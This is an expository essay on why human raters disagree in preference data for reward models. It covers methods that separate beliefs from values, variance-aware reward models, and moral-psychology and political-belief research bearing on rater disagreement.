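Marklund and Van Roy do separate goals from beliefs using a special kind of choice. Their raters compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as a robot's path across a grid. The result depends on how the learner scores a trajectory.

| Score | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | beliefs play no part in the choice |
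| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)] | the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | the person has some estimate of what comes next |

Here r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and the sums run over the steps of the trajectory. Q\* is the total reward a person can expect after taking a given action and then acting as well as possible, and V\* is the total they can expect if the first action is also the best one. The difference between them is how far the given action falls short of the best one. In the last row, V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come after the final state s_T.

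In the treasure grid, each step gives a reward of −1 and the treasure gives a large positive reward. Path A goes one step left, and path B goes two steps right. Neither path reaches the treasure, so the partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B. If people chose by partial return, everyone would choose A, but that prediction is wrong for a person who thinks left is a dead end.

Cumulative advantage fails in a different case. Suppose the grid does not wrap around, but a person thinks it does and chooses A. A learner that is given the true layout and models the person as knowing it too will wrongly infer that the person wants the robot to go left, because that is the only way it can explain the choice.

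With bootstrapped return, the learner can explain the same choice by a high V at the left edge, because this person thinks the treasure is close from there, and still assign the reward r only to the treasure. Similarly, in chess, people may often prefer sequences that capture the opponent's queen, though they want the capture only because it helps them win. The value of the capture belongs in V, and a learner that put it in r might pursue the queen even when doing so made it less likely to win.

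The learner can separate r from V because rewards build up along the trajectory, while V depends only on where it ends. If two paths end in the same cell, V adds the same amount to both, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards collected. The learner can then infer V from comparisons between paths that end in different cells.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences over complete futures, including futures that depend on chance. The second links these preferences to the choices a learner can observe. Under this axiom, the person imagines how events will unfold, and prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The imagined future can be wrong, but its long-run pattern must not depend on where it starts.

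Given both axioms, some pair of functions r and V accounts for all the person's choices between partial trajectories. In any such pair, r also ranks complete futures as the person would. Mistaken beliefs don't change this ranking because V and a constant can absorb them. In the proof, the recovered reward is the person's true reward minus the average reward per step in the future they imagine. A false belief changes that average, but subtracting the same amount from every step's reward doesn't change which future is better in the long run.

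Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same goal from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. In this test, the two trajectories in each pair always ended in different states. Learning was faster when they ended in the same state, and slower when V varied more. The simulated people chose by exactly the formula the learner was fitting, so the test shows that the method can work but not that real people choose this way.

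### Does this work for chat responses?

The theorem does not apply to the usual comparison of two chat responses. Suppose the prompt is the starting state, the response is the action, and the prompt plus the response is the final state. The score of a response is then its reward r plus V for the resulting text. Two different responses never produce the same text, so V never cancels. A learner could move any amount from r to V without changing any predicted choice.

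Treating each word of a response as a separate step doesn't help, because both responses start from the same prompt and the final text determines every step that led to it. V alone could therefore explain all the choices, with r at zero throughout. The theorem avoids this problem by using comparisons between all partial trajectories, including ones that start in different states. Preference datasets don't contain comparisons between different starting states, and it is unclear how a rater would choose between the second half of one answer and the whole of another.

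A more serious problem is that raters don't see the outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy stress that their method relies on trajectories that at least partly show whether the person's goals are being met. A rater who reads an argument for a phone ban sees only the argument. The effects on pupils would come later, so they all fall under V, which again multiplies how likely the rater thinks an effect is by how much the rater cares about it. At best, r would reflect what the rater can judge from the text, such as tone or clarity.

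The theorem also concerns one person with one set of goals and beliefs. To apply it to a group, a developer would need to know which rater made each choice and collect enough choices from each rater. The simulation needed about 15,000 choices from one person for a grid of 25 cells, while all the raters in MultiPref together made about 40,000 judgements.

Even if the method succeeded, it would not separate all three kinds of disagreement. It could show that two raters share a goal, but not whether they disagree about facts or means, because V combines everything a person believes about the future.

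The conditions are closer to being met when a model does a long task. If a rater watches a coding assistant edit a program and then sees the tests pass or fail, the record includes the outcome. A developer could also pair two attempts that end with the same working program, so any preference between them must concern how the assistant produced it. Marklund and Van Roy expect beliefs to matter more as tasks become more complex and their consequences more delayed, which would make this kind of data more useful but also harder to collect.

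### Models that learn how divided people are

Other researchers have tried to predict which pairs will divide raters. Such predictions don't require separating beliefs from values, and a developer could at least use them to treat contested pairs with more care.

Ordinary reward models don't show whether raters agreed or disagreed about a pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and measured the probability they gave the winning response on held-out pairs. After training on majority labels from MultiPref, the average was 0.79 on pairs where raters agreed, 0.80 where they diverged and 0.82 where each response had raters who significantly preferred it. Training on every rater's label lowered the averages to between 0.66 and 0.69, but they still differed little between agreed and divided pairs. Language models acting as judges also treated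 the two kinds of pair alike, naming a winner on 73.1% of the agreed pairs in MultiPref and 73.8% of the diverging ones.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single number, so it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. The gap is zero both when people split evenly between firm support for a phone ban and firm opposition to it, and when everyone finds two responses equally good.

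Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model that treats a rater's reward for each response as a draw from a normal distribution, and predicts that distribution's mean and variance. The model predicts a tie if the draws for two responses are less than 0.5 apart, a slight preference if they are from 0.5 up to 1.5 apart, and a significant preference if they are further apart. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted mix of labels matches the raters' labels. A pair counts as likely to divide raters if the means are close compared with the spread. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5. This model flags a response as divisive when scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

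The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher disagreement score to a random pair on which raters significantly diverged than to a random pair from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for a standard Bradley–Terry model to 0.615 for the model with means and variances. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 to 0.648 for the model that predicts scores. Neither the mean-and-variance model nor the standard one was clearly better at predicting which response raters preferred.

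Despite these improvements, the models still put about 35 to 39 of every 100 such comparisons in the wrong order. A developer who removed the pairs with the highest disagreement scores would lose many that raters agree on and keep many that they disagree on.

A high disagreement score also doesn't show what caused the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues applied their score-predicting model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and in another eight the request was unclear. The model gave all of these prompts high scores because it predicted that their ratings would be far apart.

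### Measuring the spread properly

Even the size of the spread is uncertain when a model learns it from choices alone. In the version that Fang and colleagues study, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The r terms are mean rewards, the s terms are standard deviations, and Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is about 0.76. Doubling both means and both standard deviations leaves it at 0.76, and so does adding the same amount to both means. Pairwise choices therefore can't determine the absolute size of the standard deviations, however many a developer collects.

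Fang and colleagues solve this with two coarse labels for each response, showing whether it passes a lower and a higher quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 50% chance of passing the higher one, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Each pair of probabilities fits only one combination of mean and standard deviation.

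In tests on four preference datasets, the extra labels usually improved the reward model. A small model trained on MultiPref had an accuracy of 71.7% on the RewardBench benchmark with the ordinary method, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with the extra labels. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, one version with the extra labels scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary method.

However, the quality labels came from other reward models and language models acting as judges, not from people. Some of the improvement may reflect what those models had already learned about good responses. It is also unclear how closely a spread set by their judgements matches the spread of opinion among human raters. Labels from a varied group of people would be better evidence of disagreement, though much more expensive.

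Fang and colleagues also used the spread to choose between answers. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward after a penalty for high variance. A stronger reward model, which served as the standard of quality, gave higher scores to answers picked this way. The penalty makes sense if people disagree because an answer contains a subtle error. But it would also count against an accurate answer that many people refuse to believe, and against an answer that offends one group's values but not another's.

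### Too few raters or a real split

A pair may also appear divided because it has too few labels. If two raters split one to one, the next hundred might nearly all choose A, whereas a few more labels are unlikely to shift an even split among a hundred raters by much. The standard error of the share choosing A is about 35 percentage points with two raters and 5 with a hundred.

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* (2026) proposes a model with two outputs, or heads. One learns the average preference and the other learns how widely preferences are spread. Training updates them along separate paths, which is meant to keep a lack of data from being treated as disagreement. The aim is to help a developer decide whether to "collect more annotators" or "preserve disagreement" for each pair.

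On artificial data with known answers, the model was substantially better than a standard method at ranking which items lacked data, and it still recovered the disagreement. On divided pairs from HelpSteer3, the two estimates rose and fell together under the standard method but not under the model. This shows that the model's estimates are more independent, but not that each measures what it is supposed to measure. A preliminary simulation with held-out raters supported the rule for choosing between the two actions.

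The paper's title refers to value disagreement, but the second head measures spread from any source. One HelpSteer2 response wrongly recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes for an algebra problem. If half of a large group of raters believed the claim, adding more raters from the same population would not remove the split. Under the rule, the developer would preserve the split, and the model would learn that the false answer suits some users. More information about algebra would be more useful than more raters or a record of the split.

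### Assumptions about why raters differ

Models of individual raters provide more detail than models of spread, but they tend to assume an explanation for disagreement rather than identify one. Xu and Jurgens review more than 110 works and sort the methods into three families.

The oldest family of methods assumes that each item has one correct label, which raters report with errors. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the hidden label and each rater's error rates together. This approach makes sense for disputes about settled facts if most raters are reasonably reliable. But it would tend to treat people in rater 4's position as unreliable if it were applied to many questions like the one about phones, because they would repeatedly be in the minority.

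In a second family, a shared network processes the item and a separate predictor for each rater learns how that rater will label it. In the third, the model represents each rater as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines it with a representation of the item. Both can predict that rater 1 and rater 4 will disagree. But training to predict labels does not favor an embedding that separates a rater's beliefs from their values over one that mixes them and predicts the labels equally well.

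Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task and the raters, and find that researchers have paid too little attention to the first two. A model given only information about the rater may attribute disagreement caused by an ambiguous question or a confusing rating scale to the rater's outlook. Information about raters can still help. The survey cites a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did, and other work in which demographic details explained little about less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. These findings rely on information about people that a record of their choices doesn't contain.

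Choices on different prompts could provide some evidence if the developer knew which ones came from the same rater. Rater 1's doubt that phones harm learning should also affect their choices when a parent asks whether a phone is distracting a child from homework, but not when someone asks whether schools should require uniforms. Rater 3's concern for pupils' freedom should affect their choices on the uniform question but not the homework one. If a rater sided with rater 4 on uniforms but not on homework, a belief about phones would be the more likely explanation.

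This would work only if the same people judged many related prompts. Someone would also have to decide beforehand which beliefs and values matter for each prompt, and a mistake could make one kind of disagreement look like another. For example, raters might disagree about school uniforms because they disagree about what uniforms cost families. A model that linked uniforms only to freedom would record this as a difference in ends.

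## Do moral judgements differ because people believe different facts?

When psychologists compare moral judgements across cultures, as when a developer models raters' choices about school uniforms, an apparent difference in values may come from a belief that nobody asked about. In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar thought it morally wrong for a widow to eat fish, while Americans saw the rule as an arbitrary convention. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) describes an objection from the psychologist Elliot Turiel and two co-authors. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans presumably agree that it is wrong to insult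 one's spouse, but they don't think eating fish does so.

### Informational assumptions

Turiel defined moral wrongs by their content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They involve things like harm and injustice, whereas wearing pyjamas to school only breaks a convention. If people everywhere share this concern with harm, two people who condemn different acts may simply disagree about who gets hurt.

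In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991), the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb called the beliefs behind such judgements informational assumptions. She, Turiel and Carolyn Hildebrandt also published *Judging social issues* (1991), a monograph on how people judge social controversies. Rottman and Young, in *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, cite both works for the claim that children use their beliefs about reality to interpret social events.

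Informational assumptions include beliefs about facts, such as whether the dead have spirits that can take offence, and beliefs about means, such as whether eating fish would change how a widow behaves. So evidence that a moral dispute rests on informational assumptions suggests that it isn't about ends, but doesn't show whether it is about facts or means.

Even young children distinguish factual beliefs from moral ones. In *Young Children's Evaluations of Acts Based on Beliefs Different from Their Own*, researchers interviewed 60 children aged three, five and seven about characters who did something potentially harmful or unfair. Some characters acted on a factual belief that the child shared, some on a factual belief that the child rejected, and some on a moral belief that the child rejected. The five- and seven-year-olds judged the same practice less harshly when it came from a different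 factual belief than when it came from a different moral belief. But children of all ages still thought most acts based on beliefs they rejected were wrong. The study shows that children consider other people's beliefs when judging their actions, but not how far the children's own moral views would change if their own beliefs did.

Experiments on smacking test this more directly. In *Research Findings Can Change Attitudes About Corporal Punishment*, Holden, Brown and colleagues (2014) ran two randomised experiments to see whether adults who favoured smacking would change their minds after learning about research on it. As the title indicates, learning about research can change attitudes. Some support for smacking therefore seems to depend on a belief that it works, so part of the dispute seems to be about means. But participants might also have changed their minds because they learned that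 experts disapprove, and an average change in attitude doesn't rule out that some people would support or oppose smacking whatever its effects.

People can also learn that a moral concern they already have applies to something new. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of young people who support economic redistribution more after they become aware of the structural causes of inequality.

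### Wrong although nobody is hurt

If all moral disagreements were about who gets hurt, they should disappear when people agree that nobody does. Haidt, Koller and Dias tested this with stories about offensive but apparently harmless acts. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In the last story, which only adults heard, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

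They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. Half were adults and half were children aged 10 to 12, and each city had groups of high and low socioeconomic status. After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the participant to see the act, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also asked whether it would be all right for the custom to differ between countries. A participant who said no was treating the act as universally wrong.

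The table gives the results for adults. The last column includes only cases where a participant said that an act hurt nobody but that it would bother them to see it.

| Adult group | Stories where they saw any harm | Called universally wrong, all cases | Called universally wrong, harmless but bothersome cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, high status | 41% | 26% | 33% |
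| Porto Alegre, low status | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, high status | 28% | 14% | 10% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm, but they differed greatly in how often they condemned the acts. In Recife, the low-status group was more than twice as likely as the high-status group to call an act universally wrong, although both saw harm equally often. High-status adults in Philadelphia, who were university students, appealed to harm, rights or freedom in 59% of their explanations. Low-status adults in Recife did so in 15%, and more often mentioned respect and duty or simply restated the rule.

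Haidt and colleagues also compared how well participants' answers about being bothered and about harm predicted condemnation. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, a participant's answer about being bothered matched their answer about universal wrongness 70% of the time, compared with 56% for their answer about harm. In the four permissive groups, the answer about harm was the better predictor, matching 66% of the time compared with 55% for being bothered.

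These results are good evidence that some moral disagreements persist even when people agree about harm. The last column leaves out acts that people thought harmful and acts that didn't bother them, and only about three quarters of the adults had any cases left. The first exclusion should lower the rate of condemnation and the second should raise it, so the small difference between the last two columns doesn't show that beliefs about harm are unimportant. The groups also differed in race, religion and education, and the researchers recruited them in different ways. It is therefore hard to say why the groups disagreed, although it is still clear that they did.

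A more serious limitation is that people can agree about harm and still disagree about other relevant facts. Some participants thought the broken promise would hurt the dead mother's spirit, and the interviewers counted this as harm. Someone who thought that God forbids eating dogs, or that disrespect for the flag gradually weakens a country, could truthfully have said that nobody was hurt, but their disagreement with a Philadelphia student would still depend partly on that belief. The test for a terminal disagreement requires agreement on all the relevant beliefs, and the interviewers asked only about harm.

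### Do people believe that the act is harmless?

In later work, Haidt used a story about two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, an interviewer challenged 31 students by pointing out that nobody was harmed. At first 20% called the act OK, and only 32% did by the end, although many students couldn't defend their view. Haidt and his co-authors used the term "moral dumbfounding" for stubbornly keeping a moral judgement without having reasons for it.

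Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had a good reason, which was that they didn't believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the secrecy, 25 for the claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship, and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one part at 40 or less.

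Next, Royzman and his co-authors repeated the challenging interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that it was a given "that no harm has occurred or will occur", and none changed their verdict. Before the challenge, the 21 students had chosen an average of about two reasons each from a list of possible harms. Afterwards, the average was 0.3. Fifteen seemed dumbfounded, choosing a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. But when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Most of those who had dropped their reasons explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

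In the third study, 53 students gave their verdict and, four weeks later, said whether they believed the act was harmless and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students believed that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings, compared with 32 of the other 39. After interviews with these four, only one still condemned the act and could not reconcile this with his other answers.

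These are small studies of American students, and they don't refute the 1993 results. The 1993 interviews used different stories and asked an open question about harm, without insisting that there was none. Adults cited some harm in 38% of cases, so they evidently felt free to disagree with the story. The interviewers recorded any potential victim that participants mentioned, but they may still have missed some worries about risk because they asked whether anyone "is" hurt. Of the 21 students who condemned Julie and Mark, more chose the reason that the act "could have" harmed the siblings emotionally than the reason that it would.

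In Royzman and colleagues' third study, 42% of students said that breaking a moral norm for fun is inherently wrong even if nobody is harmed. When the researchers asked these students for a further reason, 71% of the answers appealed to general bad consequences, such as what would happen if people stopped respecting the norm. So although these students seem to differ from the other 58% in their ends, their view that a rule is right in itself may rest on a belief about what the rule achieves.

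Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe an experiment in which a distracting task made people more likely to be dumbfounded without changing their verdicts, and cite further evidence for this effect from 2023. People's verdicts therefore don't seem to depend on being able to state a reason at the time. This fits Haidt's view that intuition comes first, but it also fits the view that people have reasons and need some effort to put them into words.

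The main lesson for anyone sorting disagreements by kind is that questions beginning "assume that" need a check on whether people accept the assumption. Suppose a developer tells rater 1, who doubts that phones harm learning, to assume that they do, and the rater still opposes a ban. The rater may have kept doubting the harm while answering, as the students did with Julie and Mark, so the developer could be wrong to conclude that the rater cares more about freedom. Without the check, some factual disagreements will look like disagreements about ends.

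### When values shape beliefs

The studies so far treat beliefs as a cause of moral judgements, but a judgement can also cause a belief. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have decided that the siblings' act was wrong and then inferred that it would hurt the siblings, but still think these beliefs about harm were sincere.

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied this effect in cases where an act might be wrong in itself but have good results, such as sacrificing one person to save several, or executing murderers to deter others. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do. This held for artificial dilemmas and for real policies. Either belief could have influenced the other, so in a further experiment people read essays about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays changed readers' beliefs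 about its drawbacks and benefits, even though they gave no information about either.

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, suggest that people avoid the discomfort of a dilemma by conflating what is morally good with what works. Someone who thinks that executions are wrong but save lives faces a hard choice, which becomes easy if they believe that executions don't deter anyone.

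Groups can strengthen the effect. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto explain the factual divide between American conservatives and liberals in three steps. An issue takes on moral significance, people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral view of it, and those around them reinforce these beliefs. A parent might see a phone ban as authoritarian, then come to doubt that phones distract pupils, and hear the same doubts from like-minded parents. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues have similarly linked people's cultural values to the risks they see in things like guns and climate change. *Motivated consequentialist reasoning*, a blog post from their research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, treats Liu and Ditto's findings as part of the same pattern.

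People don't always think it is a mistake to let morality influence what they believe. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies of situations such as learning that a friend may have committed a crime. Participants treated moral considerations, such as loyalty to the friend, as legitimate grounds for believing something the evidence didn't support. Asking people to be sincere would not remove this influence, because they may sincerely believe what they think they ought to believe.

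This complicates the expected-utility formula, which has separate terms for probabilities and values. The formula can still describe each person correctly, but if values influence probabilities, raters with different ends will tend to have different beliefs too. Suppose rater 1 values pupils' freedom at 9 rather than 4, and partly for that reason doubts that phones harm learning. If the rater puts the probability of harm at 0.2, the learning regained from a ban is worth 1.8, which is less than 9, so the rater opposes the ban. If evidence raised the probability to 0.9, the learning would be worth 8.1, and the rater would still oppose it. Rater 1 and rater 4 would disagree about whether phones harm learning, but settling that question would not change either one's choice.

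### Paying people for correct answers

People may also say things they don't believe. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions whose answers reflect well or badly on a party. Some may choose the answer that favours their party to show support for it. A small payment for accuracy gives them a reason to say what they believe instead.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which some participants could earn money for correct answers. The researchers also tested payments for answering "don't know", since people who don't know may otherwise pick the answer that suits their party. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Econlib (2013), payments reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55% on average in one experiment and 60% in the other. In the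 published version, Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and they also find that people are often aware that they don't know the answer.

The researchers behind a later experiment concluded that political cheerleading could not explain the whole partisan divide in factual beliefs. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports that participants chose one of five articles on a topic, such as background checks for gun buyers, and then judged whether statements about it were true. The articles came from one left-leaning, one right-leaning, one specialist and two mainstream sources. Some participants were paid for correct answers. If people choose different sources even when they are paid to be accurate, they can end up sincerely believing different things.

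The two results are compatible, because cutting a gap by 55% or 60% still leaves 40% to 45% of it. If supporters and opponents of a phone ban were 40 percentage points apart on whether phones harm learning, and payments worked equally well on them, the gap would shrink to 16 to 18 points. The effect could be smaller for raters, who have less reason to cheer when the question has nothing to do with a party. Someone who wants the money may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it, so the remaining gap may slightly understate the real difference in beliefs.

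### Words that describe and judge at once

There is also a philosophical objection to separating facts from values. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams discussed "thick" ethical concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage. Calling an act brutal describes what happened and also counts it against the person who did it. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who reports that a ruler's cruelty provoked a rebellion seems to be describing the ruler and explaining the rebellion, but is also condemning the ruler by calling him cruel.

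"Harmful" often works in this way. Some participants in the 1993 interviews said that the flag itself was harmed when the woman cut it up. They agreed with everyone else about what happened to the cloth, so their answer seems to express a view of how people should treat a flag. In the PluriHarms dataset, one rater might score a prompt about recreational drugs at 80 for harm and another at 20, even if both expect the same things to happen. The second might think that a risk people choose for themselves doesn't count as harm. Liu and Ditto reach a similar conclusion from psychology, writing that "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve" in moral reasoning (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*).

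A developer could use narrower words, for example by asking whether pupils' test scores would rise if a school banned phones, rather than whether phones are harmful. Defenders of thick concepts doubt that this can always work. They argue that no neutral description covers exactly the acts that people call cruel, because seeing what those acts have in common requires understanding the point of condemning cruelty.

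That may be right about the concept as a whole, but sorting a particular disagreement doesn't require a neutral definition of cruelty. If two raters agree on what a response says and how the user would probably react to it, but still disagree about whether it is cruel, they differ in how they judge those things. Putnam himself rejected a strict dichotomy between facts and values but accepted that distinguishing between them can be useful in some contexts.

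The objection does limit what a narrower question can achieve. Someone has to decide that test scores are the relevant measure of learning, and a rater may care more about curiosity or friendship. That rater's answer to the narrow question is clearly factual, but it may have little to do with why they made their choice.

### What a rater's stated belief is evidence of

Suppose a rater who chooses the response opposing a phone ban says that phones don't harm learning. This is good evidence that the rater would offer that belief as a reason. It is weaker evidence that they hold it, since they may be expressing allegiance or covering up a guess. It is weaker still as evidence that the belief led to the choice, because the rater may have formed the belief because of the choice or the values behind it. To show that the belief affects the choice, a developer would need to see the choice change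 when the belief does, as happened with attitudes to smacking.

A stated belief is more informative when it counts against the rater's own choice than when it supports it. Rater 3 accepts that phones harm learning and that a ban would reduce their use, but still opposes the ban. Loyalty to a side and the wish for facts to fit one's moral views would both push rater 3 to deny these claims, so the admission is probably sincere. It also makes it more likely that rater 3 and the ban's supporters have different ends, though rater 3 may hold some other belief about bans that nobody asked about.

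Relying on raters' stated beliefs will tend to make disagreements look more factual than they are, because people with different ends also report different facts. Asking raters to assume a fact has the opposite bias if they don't accept the assumption, because their continued disagreement looks like a difference in ends. A developer could use both methods and put more trust in the cases where the two agree.

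## Can raters be asked about facts and values separately?

To learn why raters disagree, a developer can ask them for more than a choice between responses. Raters can score separate qualities of a response, explain their choice in writing, say what they would choose if a disputed claim were true, or estimate how likely the claim is to be true. An interviewer can also ask them at length what they care about.

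### Scores for separate qualities

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness score served as the overall rating.

In principle, the correctness score could separate beliefs from ends. On the phone panel, rater 1 would mark response A down for the claim that phones harm learning, and rater 2 would mark it down for the claim that a ban would cut phone use. Rater 3 would accept both claims and still prefer B. The score would set rater 3 apart but would not distinguish rater 1's disagreement about facts from rater 2's disagreement about means.

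In practice, HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness scores hardly differ. Their correlation across responses is 0.943, so correctness accounts for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness. Helpfulness correlates less with coherence (0.50), complexity (0.18) and verbosity (0.06). Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more to how helpful the responses seemed because nearly all of them were coherent.

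The scoring guidelines suggest another explanation. A response earned the top mark for correctness only if it contained nothing false, left out no necessary details and fully completed the task. Rater 3 could therefore give response A a low mark for correctness because it ignores pupils' freedom, and a disagreement about ends would look like one about facts. Raters also ticked separate boxes for incorrect information and for missing key information, so the boxes would be more useful than the score for sorting disagreements.

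Zhang and colleagues say that people's judgements of correctness and overall quality agree almost perfectly. But the correlation is measured across responses, and nearly everyone will give low marks on both to a response full of errors. It doesn't show that raters who disagree about a response's helpfulness also disagree about its correctness. Wang and colleagues had also removed about 10% of samples because the raters' helpfulness scores were too far apart. A better test would take raters who agree that a response is correct and count how often they still disagree about its helpfulness.

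### Written reasons

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters scored both responses, chose one and then explained their choice in writing, using about 100 words on average. A language model classified 78% of the explanations as discussing helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% coherence and 24% verbosity.

A rater's written reasons can correct a wrong guess about why they made a choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The shorter response asked the user to rephrase this in English. The longer one said that it didn't understand the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asked what they meant. The rater chose the longer response and wrote that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and dismissive. Without that reason, an observer might have concluded that the rater wanted more detail.

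Some of the reasons raters write are more informative than others. "A exaggerates the harm from phones" would point to a factual disagreement, but "B is more balanced" could come from any of the three raters who chose B.

Raters also seldom mention values. Bell and colleagues searched for keywords in the reasons that HelpSteer2 raters gave and in the statements that PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the statements, and words about safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%. The prompts explain part of this gap, since HelpSteer2 excludes harmful content. Bell and colleagues add that a principle models already follow will seldom come up when people compare the models' responses. Raters' reasons are therefore likely to reveal more about errors and style than about ends.

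A more basic objection is that raters may invent their reasons after choosing. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters discussed qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness in only 5.9% of their explanations, although earlier research had found that such qualities substantially influence people's judgements. The paper takes this as a sign that its guidelines kept raters focused on substance. But raters could also have chosen a response for its charm and then written about accuracy because they had learned from the guidelines what counts as a good reason.

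In an experiment in the same paper, a model trained to write out the raters' reasons before naming the better response scored 88.1 on the RewardBench benchmark. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the better response. Perhaps the reasons left out much of what had influenced the choices. However, writing a paragraph is harder than picking a response, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can identify why people disagree.

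A developer could check a rater's reasons against that rater's other choices, such as those on school uniforms. Bell and colleagues did something similar for a whole dataset, turning reasons into general principles and keeping those that best predicted the recorded choices. An invented reason would often fail this test, but a reason could pass without having caused the choice.

### Principles inferred from choices

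If raters gave no reasons, a language model can try to guess them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse a training method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses using a written list of principles, or constitution. Their method starts from the choices and works back to a list:

1. A language model sees a pair and the winner, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
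2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs.
5. The principles that best predict the recorded choices go into the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which they had reversed every label, so that the model's own judgment of quality would mislead it. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs when given principles drawn from 65 pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. The method also suggested that one group of PRISM participants preferred concise responses and another wanted more detail.

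These principles describe patterns in the choices and may not be the raters' own reasons. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well. On the phone panel, the principle "choose the response that protects pupils' freedom" would correctly predict that raters 1, 2 and 3 choose B, even though raters 1 and 2 value freedom no more than rater 4 does.

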